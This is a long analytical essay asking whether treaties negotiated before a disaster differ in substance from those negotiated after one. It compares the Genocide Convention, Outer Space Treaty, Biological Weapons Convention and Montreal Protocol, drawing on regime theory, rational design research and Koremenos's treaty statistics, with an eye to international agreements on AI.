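# Did treaties drafted before a disaster differ in substance from those drafted after one?

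## The question, the four treaties and what counts as before or after

States have written some of their best-known treaties after mass killing or environmental damage, and others to prevent a harm that nobody had yet suffered. The usual examples of the first kind are the Genocide Convention of 1948 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The usual examples of the second are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The question is whether this difference in timing affected what the treaties contain, how exact they are and how long they last.

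The answer matters to people who want states to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to decide whether to press for a treaty now or expect one only after an accident. They also rely heavily on precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments may have more confidence in a condition that has worked in an earlier agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft treaty, is more cautious. It says past agreements show that similar mechanisms are feasible, but not that they will work for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, records an objection about timing from critics who contrast the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima with the present lack of consensus on AI risks.

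### How a treaty comes about

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for making treaties. Negotiators settle a text and formally adopt it, either by the consent of all the states taking part or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. States then sign it, which usually obliges them only not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a state can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state commits itself to the treaty by a separate act, ratification. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition in its own text, most often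 a number of ratifications. It then binds the states that have ratified or acceded to it, which are called its parties.

A treaty can take years to go from negotiation to entry into force. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention to 1969–1971, after a long deadlock that eased when Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the negotiating committee in Geneva finished its work on 28 September. Governments began to sign on 10 April 1972. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and President Gerald Ford did not sign the American one until January 1975. The convention entered into force that March. It could therefore be dated to 1971,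 1972 or 1975. For a question about content, 1971 matters most because that is when negotiators stopped changing the text. UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention* lists 187 parties and four states that have signed but not ratified.

A treaty's practical effect also depends on reservations and withdrawal. A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the effect of a provision on itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but several states attached reservations that kept their right to retaliate in kind. UNODA notes that this reduced the ban to a promise not to use such weapons first. Withdrawal means leaving a treaty, and many treaties state the terms for it. Where a treaty does not, the general rule is that a party may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies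 it.

Some subjects get two treaties in sequence: a framework convention that sets aims and procedures, then a protocol under it that adds specific duties. Ozone is the standard case. In March 1985 states adopted an ozone convention in Vienna, unconnected with the Vienna convention on the law of treaties. The *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records that the drafting group had worked under the title "Global Framework Convention". The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), obliges parties to take "appropriate measures", cooperate in research and exchange information. It sets no limit on any chemical but gives the parties' conference the power to adopt protocols, and the Montreal Protocol supplied the limits thirty months later. The convention was not yet in force when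 diplomats finished that protocol. According to UNEP's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, it came into force a year later, on 22 September 1988. Not every protocol belongs to a framework convention; the Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, does not.

### The four treaties

The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted the **Genocide Convention** on 9 December 1948, and it entered into force in January 1951. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) lists five acts, among them killing and the forcible transfer of children, that amount to genocide when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. Parties must prevent and punish the crime in peace as well as in war. The Nazi murder of Europe's Jews is usually considered the event behind the treaty.

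The **Outer Space Treaty** opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October. Its text, in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), forbids parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, to build military bases on the Moon or to claim territory there. The drafters took most of the principles from a 1963 General Assembly declaration, according to *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the UN's space office (UNOOSA). The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, classes it as a treaty negotiated before a major disaster.

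The **Biological Weapons Convention** of 1972 prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. The Global Governance Forum (2024) calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. People class it as a treaty from before a disaster because no large biological attack seems to have prompted it. But it builds on the Geneva Protocol, which came out of the First World War, when poison gas caused over a million casualties, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* weapons, a short official history. Whether the convention counts as "before" therefore depends on which disaster one has in mind.

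States adopted the **Montreal Protocol** on 16 September 1987. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 is usually said to have led to the treaty, but this is disputed.

### Four tests of timing

A triggering disaster is a harmful event, or the discovery of one, that on somebody's account caused a treaty. A pre-disaster treaty is one that states negotiated before any such event, and a post-disaster treaty is one that they negotiated after it. To sort treaties it looks sufficient to compare two dates. In practice four questions matter, and they can have different answers:

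- Had the harm occurred?
- Did the negotiators know of it?
- Did they accept an explanation of its cause?
- Did it put the treaty on the agenda?

The two conventions that followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant count as "after" by every test. The reactor blew up on 26 April 1986. The Option Space recounts that workers at a Swedish plant were the first outsiders to notice, when they measured abnormal radiation on 28 April, and that Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Scientists could trace the fallout to one Soviet reactor. Within five months states had concluded binding agreements on early warning and on assistance after nuclear accidents. A treaty concluded on 27 April would also have come after the disaster, but foreign negotiators would not have known that it had happened. For ozone the comparable gap lasted years, because the layer over Antarctica had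 been thinning well before anyone published the fact.

People may also agree that a harm exists but disagree about where it came from. Governments quarrelled over whether the virus that causes COVID-19 had passed naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The Option Space describes that dispute as a notable barrier to the kind of quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl. Members of the World Health Organization still reached a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks. An unsettled cause probably affects which treaty is possible more than whether any treaty is possible. States can agree to share vaccines and samples without settling where a virus came from, but a strict treaty on laboratory safety would be much harder to justify.

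Some disasters with a clear cause led to no treaty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 brought stricter American rules and some voluntary international programmes. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but states responded with a non-binding action plan. For nearly all of history there was no convention against genocide, though the preamble of the 1948 convention acknowledges that genocide has caused great losses "at all periods of history".

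An event can also prompt a treaty without being the disaster itself. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people and started no nuclear war, though President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of one at a third or more. The Moscow–Washington hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year. Such an event is a warning shot, meaning that it reveals a larger future danger without being that danger. (The Option Space uses the term more loosely and applies it to Chernobyl too.) A treaty that follows a warning shot is pre-disaster if the test is whether the harm had occurred, but looks post-disaster if the test is what put the treaty on the agenda. A single label hides this difference, so it helps to report the two answers separately.

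### Six features for comparing the texts

The table sets out six points for judging whether two treaties differ in substance, with a weak and a strong version of each. Most of the examples come from the treaty texts. For enforcement, *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn, 2012) tabulates which agreements have any provision. For verification, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the inspections under START I, a treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

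| Feature | Meaning | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which acts, objects and actors the rule reaches | Geneva Protocol: bans only the use of biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention: bans making and keeping them |
| Precision | How far the text alone settles whether an act breaks the rule | Ozone convention of 1985: "appropriate measures" | Montreal Protocol: CFC consumption at no more than half the 1986 level from July 1998 |
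| Verification | How parties check that others comply | Biological Weapons Convention: parties consult one another | START I: short-notice inspections, and a permanent watch at some sites |
| Enforcement | What happens to a state that breaks the rule or stays outside it | Partial nuclear test ban of 1963: no provision | Montreal Protocol: parties stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties |
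| Adjustment | How parties can change duties without a new treaty | Outer Space Treaty: an amendment binds only states that accept it | Montreal Protocol: a qualified majority can deepen the cuts for every party |
| Exit | How a party may leave | Outer Space Treaty: a year's notice, no reasons | Genocide Convention: no exit for ten years, then one chance every five |

A strong treaty is not necessarily a good one, because a treaty that is hard to leave may deter states that would have joined a looser one, and a very precise rule can become obsolete when technology changes. The features also depend on each other. Verification works better with precise rules, since inspectors can compare a country's CFC figures with its limit but can do little with a duty to take appropriate measures. A treaty can also be strong on one feature and weak on another. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example,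 is strong on scope but weak on verification, so adding the six features into a single score makes little sense.

### What four famous treaties can show

The sample of four treaties is small and not random, since these are the treaties that people remember. The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research finds that scholars draw on a familiar set of institutions and arms control agreements, and Wasil and colleagues take their lessons from five arrangements that all came into being. The Option Space states that it picked cases that were well documented and often cited by writers on AI governance, though it did include disasters that led to no treaty. The Montreal Protocol is especially unusual. In 2009, it and its parent convention became the first treaties in UN history that every state had joined, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

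Any such list leaves out the negotiations that failed. Poison gas led to the Geneva Protocol, but the State Department's history also describes a later negotiation, the Disarmament Conference of 1932–1937, where states tried to ban the production and stockpiling of chemical and biological weapons and could not agree. That conference also came after the disaster, but it left no treaty to compare. If talks after a disaster tend either to collapse or to produce a strong text, a reader of the surviving texts will overestimate the effect of disasters. Larger samples do not fully solve this problem, because the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty they conclude but not the talks that failed.

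The four treaties also differ in subject. One is about crime, one about chemicals in trade and two about weapons. Governments can measure tonnes of CFCs but not an intention to destroy a people, so the Montreal Protocol might well have been more exact than the Genocide Convention regardless of timing. Two treaties on each side are too few to separate the effect of timing from the effect of subject.

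Four cases can disprove a general rule. The Genocide Convention followed one of the worst disasters on record but, as Schabas points out in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, set up no monitoring body, so disasters do not always produce treaties with strong monitoring. But four cases cannot show the usual size of an effect or prove that timing caused a difference. That requires statistics on many treaties, where a single odd case matters less, and negotiating records, which can show whether delegates were reacting to a disaster at all. The most useful evidence may come from subjects that states regulated both before and after a disaster, because the subject stays the same while the timing changes.

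## What theory predicts, and what large samples of treaties show about design

Political scientists, economists and lawyers have several explanations for why states agree to rules and why the rules take the form they do. Most of these explanations depend on what governments know when they negotiate. A disaster changes that knowledge, so each theory implies something about how a treaty written after a disaster should differ from one written before it. These implications are mostly inferences, because the theorists were writing about uncertainty, political agendas or technology and seldom compared the two kinds of treaty directly.

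### Oran Young on uncertainty and shocks

Oran Young, an American political scientist, studies regimes, his field's term for the rules and procedures that govern one area of international life and usually rest on a treaty. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he tried to explain why states build regimes for some cross-border problems and fail to for others that look similar.

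Textbook models of bargaining assume that negotiators know their options and what each option is worth to them, so they only have to divide a fixed gain. Young thinks treaty negotiators rarely know this much, because they discover options as they talk and cannot tell how a rule will affect them in twenty years. They also usually need everybody's consent. He calls this institutional bargaining.

Ignorance can make such bargaining easier. Young borrowed the explanation from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who wrote about how people choose a constitution. For example, a state deciding whether to accept a rule about damage from falling satellites may not know whether it will one day launch satellites or only have them fall on its territory. Because the rule will be hard to change later, the state has reason to favour one that it could tolerate in either position, and other states that are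 equally unsure will look for the same kind of rule. This uncertainty about how a rule will affect them is called the veil of uncertainty. It resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society, whereas Young's negotiators really do not know their future. Young wrote that institutional bargaining can succeed only if imperfect information "ensures that a veil of uncertainty prevails".

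He also hypothesized that shocks or crises from outside the negotiations, such as the discovery of the ozone hole, "increase the probability of success in efforts to negotiate the terms" of regimes. Treaty talks tend to turn into quarrels about who will pay. A shock reminds the parties what they have in common and can break a stalemate.

These two hypotheses can conflict, because a disaster that increases the pressure to agree can also reduce governments' uncertainty about who will gain and lose from a treaty. After an oil spill, a country with polluted beaches knows that it is a victim, and a country with a large tanker fleet knows that it will bear the cost of stricter rules. Both hypotheses can hold for the same event only if it reveals the danger without revealing which states the remedy would help or hurt. A shock should therefore help most when every state seems to be at risk, and least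 when it divides states into victims and culprits.

Young (2012) wrote in *Sugaring off* that the thicker the veil of uncertainty, the more likely states are to attach conditions to their commitments, choose agreements that are easy to leave, or set a date on which the commitments lapse. He added that uncertainty may also make them more open to arguments about fairness. On this account, states reach agreement more easily before a disaster but commit themselves less firmly.

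A shock can also end a regime. In 1911 states created a regime for the North Pacific fur seal, partly because commercial hunting had severely reduced the herds. Students of wildlife management long regarded it as a striking success. Then the seal population fell sharply in the 1980s, and many American animal rights advocates decided that the regime could not cope. The United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending it, and the regime collapsed almost immediately. According to Young, changes in coastal states' rights over the sea also contributed, because the regime had no means of adapting to them.

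Young and Gail Osherenko organised a test of his hypotheses on six environmental and resource issues in the Arctic. They found evidence against only two hypotheses, in one case each. The result is encouraging, but five of the six cases ended in a regime, so they cannot show much about why negotiations fail.

### Rational design

Later scholars studied what states agree on, rather than whether they agree. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) note that international institutions differ radically. Some are open to every state and others to only a few; some give each member one vote and others weight votes; some have a powerful central body and many have no organisation at all. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue that institutions differ because states design them to solve different problems. They compare institutions on membership, scope,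 centralisation, control and flexibility.

In this approach, two kinds of uncertainty call for different clauses. Governments may be uncertain about the state of the world, meaning how large a treaty's benefits will be and who will get them. A limited duration addresses this by letting the parties renegotiate when they know more. Governments may also be uncertain about behaviour, meaning whether other parties are obeying. A limited duration does not expose cheating, so the parties need monitoring for that.

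An invented example shows how this reasoning applies to treaty duration. Suppose a treaty gives two states joint benefits worth 10 a year. They expect to share these equally, but events may shift the split to 9 and 1, with each state equally likely to get the larger share. Each would still get 5 on average, but a cautious government would value this gamble at less than 5. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it receives, a common way to model caution, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain 4, because the average of √9 and √1 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. The government would give up as much as 1 a year for a clause that ends the treaty on a fixed date and lets the parties restore an equal split. If the worst split were 8 and 2, the clause would be worth only 0.5. If the burden of a new negotiation outweighed the clause's value, the government would prefer a treaty with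 no end date. Treaties should therefore be shorter when uncertainty is greater, governments are more cautious and renegotiation is easier.

Barbara Koremenos, the first of the three authors, has since developed the approach furthest. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, goes so far as to argue that, where uncertainty about the consequences is high, states will not make an agreement at all unless it has a limited duration. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union fought hard for their own position on its duration but eventually compromised with the states without nuclear weapons, which got a treaty with a limited term. (The parties made it permanent in 1995.)

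Governments learn a good deal from a disaster about the state of the world, but almost nothing about whether their rivals will cheat. They should therefore accept longer commitments and treaties that are harder to leave, but want no more monitoring than before. If the cause of a disaster stays unknown, as with the origin of the virus behind COVID-19, governments may end up less certain than they were, and they should then prefer shorter commitments and easier exits.

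Treaties need punishment clauses when their parties are tempted to cheat. Under some environmental agreements, each party would do best if all the others cut pollution and it did not, so it makes sense for the parties to let a third party handle disputes and penalties. By contrast, states may argue about which technical standard to adopt, but once they have chosen one, none gains by using another, so there is little need for penalties. Koremenos reports that agreements that need a punishment clause to hold together usually have one.

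The Biological Weapons Convention fits this account poorly. A state can gain from breaking it in secret, and other states struggle to tell who has done so, yet the parties agreed to little more than consulting each other. A defender could reply that in 1971 governments thought the weapons had little military value, so the temptation to cheat was small. That may be correct, but it shows how easily the theory can be made to fit a case that seems to contradict it, because one can nearly always imagine a problem that a given clause was meant to solve. The only protection is to record the problem independently of the clause, as Koremenos did in her later work.

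The founding article concedes that states misunderstand their circumstances and make mistakes, and observes that institutions outlast the conditions in which states made them. Germany and Japan have modest roles in the United Nations because the victors of the Second World War excluded them from the Security Council in 1944–45, and they have not been able to reverse the decision. The UN Charter is a post-disaster treaty, and its makers wrote the balance of power of that moment into it. Agreements made soon after a disaster may generally contain more of this kind of detail, which can become a burden when circumstances change.

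### Political agendas, domestic opposition and the cost of waiting

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed a theory of why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He drew on about 250 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. He described three processes that run largely independently. Problems gain and lose attention, sometimes because of a dramatic event. Specialists work out proposals over many years, often without attention from anyone in power. Politics changes with elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. It usually closes soon, so advocates who have a proposal ready succeed and those who start drafting after the event tend to be late.

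Kingdon was writing about domestic policy in one country, whereas treaties need many governments to be willing at once. If his account also applies to treaties, it casts doubt on the comparison between those drafted before and after a disaster. The disaster would determine when states sign, but the substance of the treaty would come from earlier drafting, even if states concluded it a few months after the accident. The conventions that followed Chernobyl may be an example, since Young cites an account of the legal work that preceded them. Advocates may also attach an old proposal to a new problem that it fits badly, which would make a post-disaster treaty less suited to its disaster than expected.

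Jide Nzelibe, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued that treaties negotiated without domestic conflict break down more easily. Opposition reveals who stands to lose, so the government can compensate these groups, soften the terms or drop a treaty that it could not sustain. If nobody objects, those who stand to lose may not have noticed yet, and they can turn against the treaty later.

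Pre-disaster treaties look vulnerable on Nzelibe's argument, since a ban on something that no company does and no army wants will meet little resistance. But a disaster can also silence opponents. An industry that has just poisoned a river is in no position to lobby, and it may resume its opposition when public anger fades. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone argued against the treaty at the time, and the date of the disaster is only a rough guide to that.

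In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. Once its harms are visible, people have built factories, careers and habits around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's argument treats the lack of an established industry as an advantage for early control, whereas Nzelibe's treats it as a hidden weakness. Which argument applies depends on whether a ban stops the industry from forming. If it does, there will be no lobby to attack the treaty. If the industry forms anyway, for instance because the technology has many permitted uses, the treaty will meet the opposition it escaped at the start.

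Cases from other fields support the second half of the dilemma. *The Study of International Regimes*, a research survey by Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), contrasts problems that give early warning with problems that become visible too late. Overfishing often produces no crisis until too few fish remain for any response to work. Policymakers noticed the debt crisis of developing countries only when it was already very hard to solve.

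Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, which in a treaty means including an adjustment clause. Levy and colleagues similarly distinguish regimes that can revise their own rules from static ones, which can be brittle when circumstances change. They note that the first measures on the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic Sea were "grossly inadequate" and that all three regimes improved because their members kept revising them.

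### Where the predictions conflict

The table shows how theory predicts a post-disaster treaty will differ from a pre-disaster one on the same subject. Nzelibe has no column because his argument concerns how long a treaty survives and implies little about any one clause.

| Feature | Young | Rational design | Kingdon | Collingridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No clear difference | Depends on the problem | As in the existing draft | Narrower, with exceptions for established users |
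| Precision | Probably higher | Higher, if states disagree less | As in the existing draft | Higher |
| Verification | No clear difference | Depends on how hard it is to see cheating | As in the existing draft | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference | Depends on the temptation to cheat | As in the existing draft | No clear difference |
| Adjustment | Fewer conditions | Less need for it | As in the existing draft | Less need for it |
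| Exit | Harder | Harder, with longer commitments | As in the existing draft | No clear difference |

Young and the rational design school both start from uncertainty and reach the same view of exit. They differ on whether uncertainty makes a treaty more likely. Young thinks states agree more easily when they don't know their future interests, while Koremenos treats this uncertainty as an obstacle that states overcome by limiting the treaty's term. The two views are compatible if uncertainty makes a loose agreement easy to reach and a firm one difficult, which may well be the best reading of both.

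None of these theories clearly predicts that disasters produce more verification or enforcement. Many people expect this, presumably because they think fear makes governments accept intrusions on their sovereignty that they would otherwise refuse. Rational design, however, mostly concerns what governments need rather than what they are willing to accept. If treaties drafted after a disaster had stronger inspections than treaties on the same subject drafted before one, rational design would leave out an important influence on treaty design.

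Kingdon's prediction is the hardest to test from the treaty texts alone. If a post-disaster treaty is more precise than an earlier one, the disaster may have caused the difference, or specialists may simply have had more time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing the final text with the drafts that existed the day before the disaster.

### Statistical evidence on design

Famous treaties are a tiny share of the total. Almost 200,000 international agreements and amendments are now in force, and around 500 new agreements entered into force in 2013. Many have only two parties. Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders recorded the problems the states faced, such as uncertainty or a temptation to cheat, and a separate team recorded hundreds of details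 of the texts. This prevented coders from inferring that states feared cheating because a treaty had a strict inspection clause.

The clearest result about timing concerns duration. An earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), derived predictions from a formal model like the example above and tested them on a random sample from the same four subjects. The results strongly supported the predictions that states use limited terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are averse to risk, and less when the cost is high. A treaty drafted before a disaster should therefore tend to have an end date, if its negotiators were more uncertain.

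The Outer Space Treaty fits the theory only in part. Its parties can leave easily, on a year's notice, as the theory predicts, but the treaty has no end date. Koremenos argues that easy withdrawal is no substitute for a short term, because each kind of flexibility solves a different problem. Withdrawal lets a dissatisfied state leave, while an end date brings all the parties back to negotiate.

In her figures, the typical agreement has a limited duration and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause (a rule that lets a party suspend its duties in an emergency), and it creates no new international body. Just over half of agreements provide for monitoring, though this may only mean that parties report on themselves. About half have rules for settling disputes. About 96 percent contain some form of flexibility, so a flexible clause alone is little evidence that a treaty is weak.

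The subject of a treaty makes a large difference:

- **Duration.** More than 80 percent of economic agreements have a limited term, against just over half of environmental ones.
- **Dispute settlement.** Fewer than a third of environmental agreements have rules on it. The share among human rights agreements is about twice as high.
- **Monitoring.** In 63 percent of disarmament agreements an intergovernmental organisation takes part in monitoring. The figure for other security agreements is below a quarter.
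- **Punishment.** Almost half of economic and human rights agreements have formal provisions, far more than environmental and security agreements.
- **Reservations.** When they entered into force, 32 percent of human rights agreements had reservations attached, compared with 1 percent of economic agreements.

These gaps show in numbers how hard it is to compare the Genocide Convention with the Montreal Protocol, which differ in subject as well as timing. Economic agreements are also far more precise on average than human rights agreements. But Koremenos reports that human rights agreements no longer look unusual in their precision and reservations once she controls for the problems states were trying to solve. Vague language can be deliberate. When states in the Americas could not agree on how their human rights convention should treat the unborn, they ended the dispute by adding "in general"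 before a phrase that protected life from conception.

Her sample, like any drawn from registered treaties, leaves out failed talks, and she devotes an appendix to the possible selection effects. If uncertainty prevents some treaties, those that are concluded will come disproportionately from cases where negotiators found a clause to deal with the uncertainty. The link between uncertainty and short terms would still be real, but it would not show how often uncertain governments walked away.

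### Precision, participation and amendment

Political scientists often describe a trade-off between depth and participation, in which the more a treaty demands, the fewer states join. Researchers tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties by examining separately the features that make a treaty demanding. Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement clauses did not. Treaties that offered members assistance attracted more states, as did those with procedures for settling disputes. The finding about monitoring may not apply to arms treaties, where inspectors may see military secrets. Still, the results suggest that if a disaster leads states to write exact duties into a treaty, fewer may join unless the disaster also makes reluctant states more willing.

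Alexander Thompson, an American political scientist, has examined the climate negotiations as a case of rational design. The framework convention of 1992 set no binding national limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for rich countries, but let those countries average their emissions over five years, trade allowances and earn credits for projects abroad. Governments that were unsure what the cuts would cost had good reason to want this flexibility. The sequence fits the idea that uncertainty leads to flexible terms, but it also suggests that governments needed little flexibility while their duties were vague and demanded it when the duties became numerical. A precise treaty may therefore have more flexible clauses than a vague one even if its negotiators knew more.

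Easier amendment rules can speed up changes to a treaty, but they do not make states willing to adopt strong ones. In 1973 states agreed on a new amendment procedure for MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, and it took effect in 1983. Under the old procedure an amendment needed formal ratification, and governments could delay it for so long that a newer amendment overtook it. Under the new one an amendment enters into force after 16 months unless more than a third of the parties, with more than half of the world's shipping tonnage, object. Amendments then came into force faster, but Levy and colleagues cite a comparison of amendments before and after the change which suggests that states responded by passing only very weak ones. Governments seem to have taken more care over what they voted for once they could no longer quietly block an amendment after the vote.

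Oil pollution also provides some of the better evidence that disasters matter, though the evidence is historical, not statistical. International regulation of tankers began in 1954 after massive oil slicks on British beaches, and a series of accidents since then has kept up pressure for tighter safety and operating standards. Levy and colleagues find it hard to imagine regulation developing the same way without these highly visible events. They think that publicity about dying forests in 1981–82 similarly strengthened the European regime on acid rain. In both cases the shocks continued after a treaty existed, so part of their effect was to tighten existing rules. Comparing only the first treaty on each subject would miss this effect.

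A shock unrelated to a treaty's subject can also change the treaty. States were negotiating a regime for Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, when the First World War broke out in 1914. The treaty they concluded in 1920 was radically different from the 1914 proposals. A researcher who looked only for disasters in the Arctic would find none and might attribute the difference to the passage of time.

### How one could code treaties by timing

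No published dataset appears to classify treaties by whether states negotiated them before or after a disaster. Koremenos's coders recorded uncertainty, one route by which a disaster might affect a treaty, but her figures do not separate treaties by timing. The large-sample research therefore supports the argument that disasters lead to longer commitments by reducing uncertainty, but it has tested only whether less uncertainty leads to longer commitments.

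Researchers could test the whole chain by using Koremenos's random sample, whose texts her coders have already analysed, and having a new team record the timing of each agreement without seeing the features of its text. For each agreement, the team would identify the harm it was meant to prevent and record the result of each of the four timing tests separately. They would also need to know when talks began and when negotiators settled the text.

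The main danger is circularity. Histories of a treaty usually mention the disasters that seem to explain it, so a coder who relied on them would find a disaster behind nearly every strong treaty and overlook disasters that led to weak ones. It would be safer to compile a list of oil spills, epidemics, massacres and reactor accidents from independent records, rank them by severity, and only then look for treaties that followed within perhaps five or ten years. Repeating the analysis with different periods would show whether the result depended on that choice. Agreements that address no identifiable disaster, such as a treaty on double taxation, would form a separate group, because they would far outnumber the precautionary treaties if counted as "pre-disaster".

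The analysis should compare agreements on the same subject and with similar numbers of parties, because both matter a great deal. At least one version should not control for the negotiators' uncertainty. If a disaster changes a treaty by making governments more certain, holding certainty constant would remove the effect the study is looking for. Comparing results with and without this control would show how much of the effect comes from what governments know and how much from something else, such as public anger.

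Sample size would still be a problem. If one in ten of the 234 agreements followed a disaster, there would be only 23 of them. Since about half of all agreements provide for monitoring, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in the share that do so between those 23 and the remaining 211. The study could detect a large effect of disasters but would miss a moderate one. Environmental treaties may be a better starting point, because there are hundreds of them and because spills, die-offs and poisonings can be dated. Even then, researchers would have to compile a list of failed negotiations from conference records and diplomatic archives.

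## The four texts compared clause by clause

Without a large sample of treaties coded by whether they were drafted before or after a disaster, the next best evidence is the wording of these four. Later meetings changed the Montreal Protocol a great deal, so the comparison uses the text that diplomats adopted in September 1987, which the UK Foreign Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) reproduces. States have never amended the other three.

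The clauses can be compared for precision using the definition in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which calls a rule precise when it leaves little room for different reasonable readings. The paper contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles an hour with a ban on reckless driving. Inside a country, a vague rule can work well because judges clarify its meaning case by case. Between countries there is often no judge, and the state bound by a vague clause usually interprets it too.

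Their scale of precision has five steps. Rules on the top step raise only narrow questions of interpretation. Rules on the second raise substantial but limited questions, and rules on the third leave broad discretion. The fourth step is for standards that have a clear meaning only in a particular situation, and the lowest is for clauses so vague that nobody could tell whether a state had complied.

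### The Outer Space Treaty

Article IV is the only one of the treaty's seventeen articles that restricts weapons, and it contains two bans. The first prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies and elsewhere in space (United Nations, 2002). On the Moon and other celestial bodies, Article IV also prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon.

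Article IV reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", so a satellite armed with a conventional missile does not violate it. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, though the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* says the term is commonly understood to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Ballistic missiles may also fly through space, even with nuclear warheads. Some analysts nevertheless interpret the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space. That is hard to reconcile with Article IV, since a general ban would have made the separate list for the Moon unnecessary.

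The treaty's verification provisions barely cover weapons in orbit. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but it does not apply to satellites. Article X requires parties to consider requests to observe the flight of their space objects, on conditions agreed by the states concerned. Article XI requires them to inform the UN Secretary-General and the public about their activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable". No article provides for inspecting payloads before launch. The Arms Control Association describes the treaty as having no compliance measures, which is accurate for the ban on weapons in orbit.

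Article IX requires a government to hold consultations before going ahead with any space activity that it expects to interfere harmfully with other parties' peaceful activities. A government that fears interference from somebody else may request consultations. Neither government has to change its plans afterwards. A warhead that orbited the Earth without interfering with anything might not even trigger this duty.

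The treaty is more definite about responsibility. States are responsible for their private companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise those activities (Article VI). A state that launches an object is liable for the damage it causes (Article VII). The treaty provides no complaints procedure or court. A party may give notice of withdrawal after the treaty's first year, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later (Article XVI).

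### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans making, acquiring or keeping agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes it. It does not list specific germs. Protective work, such as developing vaccines, counts as peaceful. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not include use among the forbidden acts, though a state can hardly use an agent it has never acquired.

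Unlike a list, a ban defined by purpose does not become obsolete. The convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a microbe that nobody had created in 1971. But defining the ban by purpose also means the same culture can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. The convention sets no quantity above which a stock becomes suspect.

Parties had nine months after the convention entered into force to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use (Article II). They must consult one another if problems arise (Article V). A party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts (Article VI). Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an investigation. Parties need not submit reports or accept inspectors,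 and the convention created no organisation to monitor compliance.

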